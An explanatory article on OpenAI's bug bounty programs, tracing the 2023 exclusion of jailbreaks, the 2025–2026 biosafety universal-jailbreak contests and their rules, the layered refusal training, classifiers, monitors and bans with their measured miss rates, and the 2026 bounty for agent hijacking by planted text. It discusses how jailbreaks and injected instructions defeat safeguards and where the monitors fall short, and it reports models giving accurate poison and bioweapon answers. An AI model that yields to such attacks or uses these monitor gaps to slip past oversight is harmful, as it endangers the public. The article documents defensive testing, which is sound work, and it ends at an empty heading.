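# OpenAI's bug bounty program and its biosafety jailbreak bounties

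## The 2023 security bounty and why it excluded jailbreaks

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays outsiders who find faults in its systems and report them privately. It began on 11 April 2023 with the security bounty, a public program for conventional security flaws that it runs on Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programs for clients. From the start, the program excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an answer its developer has tried to prevent. In July 2025 OpenAI began paying for one kind of jailbreak in separate invitation-only programs that test its safeguards against biological misuse. It had a fairly good reason for the original exclusion, but understanding that reason requires knowing how an ordinary bounty works.

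### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately under published rules. The browser maker Netscape launched the first one in 1995, according to the security adviser Zaira Pirzada in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Could Earn up to $20,000 Uncovering ChatGPT Vulnerabilities*. A company that runs a bounty pays for results rather than for time, as it would with a hired testing firm. Bugcrowd tells its clients that they owe money only for flaws they have validated and accepted, and that they pay the critical rate only if someone finds a critical flaw.

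The client first writes a brief listing the systems that researchers may attack, any kinds of finding that do not count, and the reward for each level of severity. Researchers file their reports through Bugcrowd's site. Bugcrowd's *Reporting a Bug* requires each report to name the target and the type of flaw and to give steps that let someone else reproduce it, preferably with a video or screenshots. A Bugcrowd engineer then triages the report by checking that the flaw is real, reproducible, within scope and not already reported. If the report passes, the engineer gives it a priority from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational, no reward) on the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, Bugcrowd's public severity scale.

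After that the client's staff reproduce the flaw, accept the report and set the reward, and Bugcrowd pays the researcher the following Wednesday. The repair usually comes days or weeks later, and the client can ask for a retest. Bugcrowd warns clients against closing a report too early, because if the flaw remains, a researcher can report it again and the client owes another reward.

Much of the labor in a bug bounty is sorting the reports, so a bounty is workable only if someone can tell quickly and cheaply which ones are right. eWeek's *Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs* gave Bugcrowd's figures for 30 months in the mid-2010s, when researchers sent 37,227 reports to 166 programs. Only 7,958, about one in five, described a valid flaw, and 175 described a critical one.

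### The launch in April 2023

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data. It said the same fault might have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program*, described other flaws OpenAI fixed that month that could have let an attacker take over accounts and read chat histories. The bounty hunter Gal Nagli had reported one of them. When another hacker, known as rez0, found more than 80 secret ChatGPT plugins, Nagli offered on Twitter to help OpenAI catch such cases in future if it set up a paid bounty, according to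 SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*.

Within weeks, OpenAI had a bug bounty program. OpenAI (2023) promised rewards from $200 for "low-severity findings" to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", and had Bugcrowd manage submissions and rewards. A single flaw usually earned between $200 and $6,500, depending on severity, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*.

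Researchers could attack ChatGPT, including its logins, subscriptions and the plugins OpenAI had built, such as its web browsing plugin. They could also attack the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, and report exposed API keys, which work as passwords to it. Paganini also lists confidential OpenAI documents leaked through outside services such as Google Workspace or Trello. The program excluded other developers' plugins, as well as attacks that used stolen credentials or tricked people into giving access. Most findings were first rated using Bugcrowd's taxonomy, but OpenAI kept the right to change any priority or reward.

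Researchers also had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI's security team released them, which the company aimed to do within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023).

Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that by the next day more than 500 people had signed up and OpenAI had paid rewards for 14 flaws. Bugcrowd's data showed that about three quarters of submissions were accepted or rejected within three hours.

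Pringle and SC Media gave $1,287.50 as the average payout, while Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program in Partnership with Bugcrowd* (2023) gave it as the total. The average is the correct reading, because 14 rewards at the $200 minimum would already total $2,800, and Pringle saw a single payment of $6,500 on the list. If the average covered all 14 flaws, OpenAI had paid about $18,000. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, so a few larger ones raised the average.

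### The case for leaving jailbreaks out

OpenAI's Bugcrowd page also had a long list of issues the company would not pay for, which BetaNews reproduced in *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*. The list began with jailbreaks, followed by getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. OpenAI also excluded what it called hallucinations, such as a model pretending to reveal secrets. The one exception to these exclusions was a problem with prompts or responses that had a directly verifiable security impact on a system in scope. A prompt that exposed another customer's data would presumably have qualified.

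OpenAI said it excluded jailbreaks because model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form, without payment, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

The bounty was narrower than OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested a few weeks earlier. Daily Maverick's *OpenAI will pay people to report vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* (2023) recounts a Twitter post in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty program or a network of "red-teamers", people who test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. He was replying to Alex Albert, a 22-year-old who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, and added that "democratised red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models. The bounty did not cover jailbreaks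 like those Albert collected. OpenAI created the network later in 2023 as the OpenAI Red Teaming Network.

The March data leak is a fair example of what OpenAI meant by a discrete bug. The company's engineers found that a request cancelled at the wrong moment could corrupt a connection, and the next user of that connection might receive someone else's data. They sent a patch to the library's maintainers, added their own checks, and could then confirm that the fault was gone.

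Jailbreaks are usually hard to fix and reproduce. A model's refusals come largely from training, so there is no single line of code to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the reported input, but a variant may still get through. The model's answers also vary between attempts, so an input that worked for the researcher may fail for the engineer who checks it.

Bugcrowd's triage questions are also hard to apply to jailbreaks. Whether a jailbreak is valid depends on how harmful the answer is, and on whether a vague or partly wrong answer counts. Two inputs that differ only in wording might be one flaw or two, and a client that treats them as two could be paying for thousands. The rule about closing reports is even harder to apply, because a client that can never honestly mark a weakness as fixed has no clear point at which a new report deserves a new reward. Pringle noted that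 OpenAI promised credit for a unique vulnerability that leads "to a code or configuration change". Few jailbreak reports in 2023 would have met that condition.

Still, the argument doesn't justify a blanket exclusion. By setting up the form, OpenAI conceded that the reports were useful to it, and in an ordinary bounty the client pays when it accepts a report, before it has repaired anything. The lack of a patch is therefore a weaker objection than the lack of a verdict on whether a report qualifies, without which nobody can say who has earned the money. Even on that point, jailbreaks differ from security flaws only in degree, because OpenAI had reserved sole discretion over how severe any of those flaws were.

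Whether jailbreaks suit a bounty also depends a good deal on how the organizer sets the task. An offer to pay for any bad output is open-ended, but the organizer can narrow it to an input that defeats one named model on a fixed list of questions. If the organizer also decides in advance what counts as an answer, each submission can be judged pass or fail. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) took roughly this form, with a single model in scope and one prompt that had to get it to answer ten set questions.

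A jailbreak fix is harder to verify. The organizer can run the winning input again after changing the system, but a refusal shows only that this input no longer works. Trying many variants or reopening the same challenge to new attackers would be more convincing. A software patch can also miss a variant of the flaw, but an engineer who knows the cause can usually say which variants the patch covers. When OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it still excluded jailbreaks, and it asked for "actionable, discrete remediation steps" for unlisted flaws that could lead directly to user harm.

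### Reactions at the time

Most experts quoted in coverage of the launch did not object to the exclusion, and one defended it. Melissa Bischoping, a research director at the security company Tanium, told SiliconANGLE that limits on scope help a company follow up on every report it gets, and that OpenAI could adjust them over time. Bischoping considered harmful output a real risk, but more a problem with the underlying model than a specific bug. Jake Moore of the security firm ESET said only that the program would not address every possible line of attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

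Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the program's nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted" and served neither the public nor OpenAI. Moussouris said that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about flaws a company chooses not to fix. These comments were about the security bounty, which excluded jailbreaks. The criticism applies more strongly to jailbreaks if OpenAI was right that they often have no direct fix, because a confidential report can then leave the weakness in place and the public unaware of it.

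OpenAI was willing to let outsiders attack its models in other settings. By May 2023, a month after the launch, it and other companies had agreed to supply models for a public red-teaming event with White House involvement (O'Brien, 2023, *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*).

### The rise to $100,000 and the running totals

On 26 March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" from $20,000 to $100,000 and announced limited-time bonuses (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The first bonus ran until 30 April and covered insecure direct object references, flaws in which a service gives a record to anyone who supplies its identifier without checking whether they are allowed to see it. For those rated P1 to P3, OpenAI doubled the reward range from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000, according to Neowin's *OpenAI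 has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*.

The old range in that comparison is the one TechTarget reported in April 2023. The fivefold increase therefore raised the maximum payout, and outside the bonus period a researcher who found an ordinary access flaw could apparently expect about what the program had paid two years earlier. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised the lower tiers in November 2026, while keeping the base maximum at $100,000 but allowing bonuses to bring a payout to $172,000.

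The 2025 changes added no rewards for jailbreaks. By then, OpenAI was funding some work on model weaknesses through research grants, which fits its claim that such problems need research more than patches. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program had funded 28 projects in two years, including some on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that a model reads.

Few totals have been published for the security bounty. The count rose from 14 rewarded flaws on the first day to 209 by the end of March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). In the days after the March 2026 launch, Quinn found 417 on Bugcrowd's page, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months (*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). The pace had roughly doubled, from about nine rewarded flaws a month in the first two years to about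 17 a month in the third. The higher maximum payout may have drawn more researchers, but OpenAI also had more products to attack by then, and the two effects can't be separated from these counts.

These reports give no participant count after the first day's 500, and no dollar total. Multiplying 417 flaws by the two known averages puts the total for the first three years at about $250,000 to $540,000. This estimate is crude because each average covers only a short period, and a few awards near the $100,000 maximum would change the total substantially.

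## The 2025 bounties for biosafety jailbreaks

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI had classified as having a "high" capability for biological risk. The same day, OpenAI opened applications for its first bio bounty, an invitation-only reward for jailbreaks of its safeguards against that risk. Once OpenAI treated the model as potentially dangerous, its case for releasing it depended on those safeguards.

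### The High designation

High is a capability level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is judged against what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

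OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT agent had crossed this threshold. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the company reasoned that several seemingly minor gains could together push a model past the threshold.

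The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that had no refusal training. They found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", Fortune reported.

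Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also have security controls that protect the model from theft. Staff first write a report on how the harm could occur and how well each safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides. The framework lists "results from public jailbreak bounties" as one example of evidence that users can't get past the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

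Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, distinguishes between arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous capabilities and arguing that it is safe even if it has them. OpenAI had relied on the first argument, writing as late as April 2025 that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. With ChatGPT agent, it moved to the second. (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also began saying in 2025 that their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities.) If OpenAI was right that its earlier models lacked such capabilities, a biology jailbreak of one of them could do only limited damage, whereas a jailbreak of ChatGPT agent could undermine the argument for releasing it.

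### The safeguards and their measured rates

OpenAI sorted biological content into three main classes. Weaponization covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers detailed help that might serve vaccine research but could also let someone build a biological threat. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

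Two automated monitors stand behind the training. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which decides what class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and scans the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI published these results:

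| Safeguard | Test material | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts from red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | Safe answers | 87.9% |
| Refusal training | Filtered high-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answers | 96.9% |
| Topic classifier | Prompts and answers resembling real traffic | Biology content caught | 96.0% |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks an earlier version missed, and borderline cases | Dangerous content caught | 83.8% |

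The training rates measure how often the model gave a safe answer without the monitors. On the red teamers' prompts, it failed about one time in eight. OpenAI chose both sets of prompts to be hard, so ordinary users would get unsafe answers far less often. But the rates don't measure what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can learn from a refusal and try something else, which a test on a fixed set of prompts doesn't include.

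The reasoning monitor missed about one in six of the items that biology experts had labeled dangerous. That is a poor rate for a last automated check, though the test deliberately included jailbreaks that got past an earlier version. OpenAI had tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, and about 35% of the items it flagged in the test were ones the experts had not labeled dangerous.

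The model's 12% failure rate on the hardest prompts can't be multiplied by the two monitors' combined miss rate of about 20% to conclude that a little over 2% of those prompts would get through. Each rate comes from a different test set, and the layers may not fail independently, because an attacker who knows about the monitors will look for an input that defeats both them and the training.

The other two layers work after a dangerous exchange has begun. OpenAI scans conversations for violations, has biothreat experts review some of them, and bans users who try to create a biological threat. In extreme cases it may notify the police. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of its own red teamers' traffic through it. Every active red teamer was flagged for human review, and staff banned the accounts. The result was good, but the test was easy because the red teamers were making dangerous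 requests as a job and had no particular reason to hide.

The last layer is fast repair. A team at OpenAI collects reports of jailbreaks from social media, the bio bounty and OpenAI's own traffic. It checks that a jailbreak is reproducible and that the monitors missed it, then patches the monitors, updates the tests and decides whether the model needs retraining. The Preparedness Framework suggests the time taken to patch a known jailbreak as a measure of this work, but the system card doesn't report it.

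### Persistent users and returning ones

OpenAI's threat model assumes that someone building a biological weapon would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. A longer effort gives monitors and reviewers more chances to notice it, but the safeguards also have to hold against someone who keeps trying, and the published rates are little evidence of whether they would.

Bans are weak protection if the banned person can open another account. OpenAI replied that it has measures to stop people from coming back or spreading their requests over several accounts, but it did not describe them or publish a success rate. One test listed in its own framework is to count how many accounts red teamers can create before they are detected. Without a result from that test, there is little reason to trust the bans to stop anyone who prepares for them.

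A ban also depends on detection. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors may leave the account looking harmless, so bans, which are meant to catch persistent users, could fail along with the other layers. Human review and outside reports give OpenAI some independent chances to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but it considered the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for them might get banned, and the bounty and the repair team would help it respond to any that came to light.

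Later reporting suggests that bans did work in some cases, but only after the model had answered. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into events of summer 2025, when hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most requests concerned poisons, and that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger.

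Pearl doesn't identify the model or say whether these exchanges came before or after 17 July, so they may not have involved the new safeguards. The exchanges do show that a ban can come after the user has already received the information. Such a ban may still prevent harm, depending on how much more help the user would have needed.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, viewed the launch more favorably. In *Risky Business*, it called the High classification a "significant step" that put safety and security first. That is fair praise for the decision to classify the model, which OpenAI could have put off for lack of proof, but it doesn't establish how well the safeguards work.

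### The rules of the ChatGPT agent bounty

A universal jailbreak is one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI made these its main concern because its threat model involves a long campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous project needs answers to 100 questions and that finding a jailbreak takes 50 failed attempts. Someone who needs a new jailbreak for every question will fail 5,000 times, risking a ban each time, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak will fail only 50 times before getting answers to all 100.

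The bounty turned this concern into a contest with ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI set these terms:

- Only ChatGPT agent was in scope.
- The researcher had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, starting from a clean chat.
- The first universal jailbreak to clear all ten would earn $25,000.
- The first team to clear all ten using several different prompts would earn $10,000.
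- OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

Applications opened on 17 July and closed on 29 July, the day testing began. OpenAI invited a vetted list of trusted biological red-teamers and considered new applicants with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and needed an existing ChatGPT account. Everyone accepted had to sign an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

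Requiring a clean chat rules out any help from earlier conversation. The submission must contain everything needed to defeat the safeguards, so OpenAI's staff can test it in a new chat. The $10,000 prize covers a lesser failure of the safeguards, in which the attacker can get every question answered but needs more than one jailbreak to do it.

The two guaranteed prizes totaled $35,000. The larger one was a quarter of the $100,000 maximum that OpenAI's security bounty offered at the time, which seems low for a flaw that could undermine the company's argument for releasing a product. But most security researchers never earn close to that maximum, and participants in the biosafety bounties knew the prize before starting.

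Under the all-or-nothing standard, the finder of a prompt that cleared eight of the ten questions was not guaranteed a reward, even though the prompt could be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that cleared all ten. A prompt that cleared all ten might still fail on other questions an attacker would need answered, since the ten are only a sample.

The system card called this a public bounty but also said that researchers could join only by invitation or application. In 2026 OpenAI described the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 bounties as private campaigns, which is more accurate. The Preparedness Framework counts the results of *public* jailbreak bounties as evidence. A public contest is valuable partly because anyone can enter and anyone can see the results, and vetting and the NDA remove much of that value. OpenAI had a reason to impose these restrictions, because a successful entry would contain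 both a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers it produced.

### GPT-5 and the moderation condition

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and treated its main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High on the same precautionary grounds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), training alone produced safe answers to 92.1% of the red teamers' prompts and 95.7% of those resembling real traffic. The model did better than ChatGPT agent on the first set and slightly worse on the second. OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors without retesting them for the new model.

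GPT-5 was also the first High model that OpenAI offered to outside developers through its API. A dangerous question sent through the API may come from a developer's customer, whom OpenAI can't see directly. OpenAI introduced a field that lets developers give each of their users a separate identifier, so that it could block one person without cutting off the whole company. It could also require identity or payment information from developers, which partly addresses the objection that banned users can return.

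OpenAI accepted applications for the second bio bounty from 25 August to 15 September, and testing began on 16 September. The application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), listed a possible award of $0 to $25,000. The prizes, ten-question format, vetting and NDA were the same as in July. Apart from the model and dates, the only substantive change in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was the requirement that the prompt succeed "without prompting moderation".

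Under the July wording, a researcher could argue that a prompt deserved the prize if the model answered all ten questions, even if the prompt set off a monitor. Before GPT-5's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals but set off the monitor, and one that evaded every layer. The September rule reserved the main prize for the second kind.

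This brought the contest closer to OpenAI's safety argument, which rests on all the layers together, but it also made an unclaimed prize harder to interpret. If a prompt produced ten full answers and the monitor flagged the conversation a moment later, the researcher would not win the prize, but an attacker would have the answers. The published rules don't say whether "moderation" means blocking an answer, warning the user or quietly flagging the account for review, and a user could read much more under some of these than under others.

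Neither contest tested the long campaign that OpenAI worries about most. A researcher with a working prompt could probably get through ten questions in one sitting, while under OpenAI's threat model, reviewers have weeks or months to notice someone. A win would therefore show that the training and monitors had failed, but it would provide little evidence about whether a ban would have stopped the same person later or kept them from returning.

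The bounties also started too late to inform the decisions to release the products. Testing began 12 days after the release of ChatGPT agent and 40 days after that of GPT-5. OpenAI relied instead on earlier tests, including repeated rounds in which the UK institute attacked prototypes and the company strengthened them. Yet both system cards cited the bounty as one reason the remaining risk was acceptable. For GPT-5, this was partly reasonable even before testing for its own contest began in September, because researchers in the first contest could already attack the monitors that the two products shared.

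### How far the design answers the 2023 objection

In 2023 OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks because they were not discrete bugs that it could directly fix. The 2025 bounties partly avoid that problem by paying the first researcher who clears the ten questions, whether or not anyone can fix the weakness afterward. Paying only the first winner also means OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether two similar prompts exploit the same flaw. But a second researcher with an entirely different jailbreak has no guaranteed reward, and so has less reason to keep looking.

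Jailbreaks had also become more practical to fix, because monitors are separate from the model and engineers can update them without retraining it. The repair team reproduces the report, finds what the system missed and patches it, much as a company handles an ordinary security flaw. Blocking one reported prompt is still easier than ruling out its variants, so the 2023 objection holds on that point.

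The ten questions also make it easier to decide who has won, but OpenAI still has to judge whether a partly wrong answer counts. It published neither the questions nor the standard for a successful answer. Keeping the questions secret is sensible, since a list of the most sensitive ones could help an attacker. But under the NDA, a researcher who disagrees with OpenAI's decision can't show the answer to anyone else.

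## The Safety Bug Bounty and the ongoing biosafety program of 2026

OpenAI had invited only vetted researchers to its 2025 contests, and its security bounty still paid nothing for most harmful model behavior. On 25 March 2026 it partly addressed this with the Safety Bug Bounty, a public program on Bugcrowd for abuse and safety risks that are not conventional security flaws. Jailbreaks were still out of scope. A month later OpenAI opened another biosafety bounty, for GPT-5.5, and in July it made that contest an ongoing private program and doubled the prize.

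### What the Safety Bug Bounty pays for

Much of the program concerns agents, products that act on a user's behalf, such as ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI (2026), a researcher can earn a reward by showing that text planted by an outsider can hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private data. The program also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, and other harmful actions if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". Quinn adds that it includes flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside systems such as email and databases.

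OpenAI also pays researchers who report leaks of its proprietary information, including model output that reveals confidential material related to the model's reasoning. The remaining category is account integrity, which includes getting around limits on automated use, faking the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evading a ban. OpenAI did not link this category to biology, but its biological safeguards depend partly on bans. Neither 2025 contest tested whether a banned user could return. Since March 2026, researchers have been able to claim a reward for finding a way to do so.

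To qualify, a hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time. A model's answers vary, so the rule lets an engineer judge an attack by running it repeatedly and counting the successes, though a short test will sometimes give the wrong result. If the engineer requires five successes in ten trials, an attack that works half the time would pass about 62% of such tests, and one that works 30% of the time would pass about 15%. The threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. Hostile text planted on a busy web page could do a lot of damage with a 10% success rate.

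OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks were mild, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers serious jailbreaks. For those, OpenAI pointed researchers to its occasional private campaigns. Applications for both bio bounties had closed by September 2025, so an outsider who found a biology jailbreak in March 2026 apparently couldn't be paid for it until the next campaign.

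Quinn reported that the Safety Bug Bounty's maximum reward was $7,500. In the first few days, OpenAI paid for two reports, at an average of $500. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort submissions together and can move them between the two programs. Flaws that give users access to data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty, where the maximum was already $100,000. The choice of program could therefore affect a researcher's pay more than the severity rating does when a report is near the boundary between the two.

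### The GPT-5.5 contest

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April and accepted applicants on a rolling basis until 22 June. It covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. The task was the same as in the GPT-5 contest but with five biosafety questions, and the first prompt to clear all five would earn $25,000. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The vetting and the NDA were much the same as in 2025.

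The restriction to Codex Desktop limits what a result could show about OpenAI's other products. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its enforcement thresholds vary between products. A person who would be banned from one product might therefore last longer in another.

OpenAI also dropped the separate $10,000 prize for clearing every question with several prompts. A team with a different jailbreak for each question could now win only a smaller discretionary award. The change fits OpenAI's focus on reusable jailbreaks, but it gave researchers less reason to look for narrower ones, which OpenAI would presumably still want to know about.

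### Five questions against ten

The 2025 contests had ten questions, so the GPT-5.5 contest looks easier. As an illustration, take a prompt that succeeds on each question with probability 0.8, and assume that the results are independent. Its chance of clearing all the questions in one run is:

- five questions: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%
- ten questions: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

On these assumptions, halving the number of questions triples the chance of winning. If researchers may retry, the same prompt would need about three runs on average to clear five questions and about nine to clear ten. Retries would therefore make winning much easier than the percentages imply, unless the monitors catch the failed runs or OpenAI bans the account. The published terms do not specify how many attempts a researcher gets.

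In practice, a prompt's results on different questions are not independent, because it faces the same model and monitors each time. If it gets past whatever makes the model refuse one dangerous biology question, it will probably do well on the others. In the extreme case, a prompt works on every question or on none, so an 80% chance of clearing one question is also an 80% chance of clearing five or ten.

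The difficulty of the questions also affects how hard the contest is. Suppose a prompt has a 95% chance of clearing each of four questions and a 20% chance of clearing the fifth. The average is still 80%, but if the results are independent, the chance of clearing all five falls to 16%. One very hard question can therefore determine whether a prompt succeeds, and five hard questions could be a tougher test than ten of mixed difficulty. OpenAI has published neither set of questions, and it changed the model and the product between rounds, so the shorter list doesn't establish that the 2026 contest was easier.

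### The ongoing program and its scope

On 9 July 2026, the day it published the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replaced the contest with the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, both for GPT-5.6 and for the remaining weeks of GPT-5.5 testing (OpenAI, 2026). Applications are now rolling, with no closing date, and people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 contest did not have to apply again. Accepted researchers must still sign an NDA before getting access to the testing platform, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). The application form includes Pakistan among the countries researchers can select.

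| Opened | In scope | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000 | None stated |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward | Not stated | $50,000 | None stated |

The ongoing format fixes the late start of the 2025 contests. A standing group of researchers can attack a new model on the day of its release and try again after OpenAI changes a monitor. OpenAI could also include models before release, but it doesn't commit to that in the announcement.

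The announcement is vaguer than the April terms. It refers to a "predefined biosafety challenge" without giving the number of questions, and it offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" but omits the earlier rule that only the first one counts. OpenAI may now pay every researcher who finds a different universal jailbreak, which would be an improvement, or the wording may just be looser.

GPT-5.6 is also a family of three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement which of them count. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the model is writing it. Luna has only the older monitors. A jailbreak that works on Luna might therefore fail on Sol, the most capable of the three.

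It is unclear from public information which models are in scope as of December 2026. OpenAI described the program as covering its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", but also said that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July and that it would tell participating researchers about later changes. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's announcement still named only GPT-5.6 after the September release, though participants may know that the newer models are covered.

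This matters because the safeguards change a good deal between models, so a jailbreak that works on GPT-5.6 Sol might well fail on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of refusal training alone, Sol answered the most severe biology prompts safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%.

Safeguards can also get worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested an early version of the model with the biology classifiers switched off. On a benchmark about evading DNA order screening, it refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, as the versions with full production safeguards had done throughout. A bounty confined to GPT-5.6 could not have caught this problem, so the bounty's value for the newest models depends on its scope,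 which OpenAI hasn't made public.

### The security rates of November 2026

In early November OpenAI raised the rates for its security bounty. Pogorelec reports that a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. For findings rated medium or above, the middle of the reward range is now, on average, more than four times what it was.

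Bonuses can raise a payout above the $100,000 base maximum. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports, and a five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers. Short campaigns to test new features will have separate bonus pools. The new reward ranges also apply to reports that had not yet received an award. If a finding rewarded in the previous 30 days would have earned more under the new rules, OpenAI will pay the difference.

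OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes. On 2 November, OpenAI said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff in using those models to attack its systems. The higher rates may be meant to attract reports of flaws that these automated searches miss.

A universal biology jailbreak now earns $50,000. That is more than the ordinary maximum for a critical security flaw but half the base maximum for an exceptional one, which can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. When OpenAI set the biosafety reward in July, the last known ceiling for ordinary security findings was $6,500. If that ceiling still applied, the biosafety reward was nearly eight times as large. After November, it was less than twice the new ceiling.

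The maximum payouts don't show what a researcher can expect to earn. The security bounty covers many kinds of flaw and usually pays something even for a modest one. In the bio bounty, a researcher may work for months and earn nothing. The published terms include no loyalty bonus and no multiplier for a good report.

OpenAI says it offers the multiplier because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. A winning jailbreak prompt would clearly demonstrate the failure but might reveal little about its cause.

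### Published outcomes

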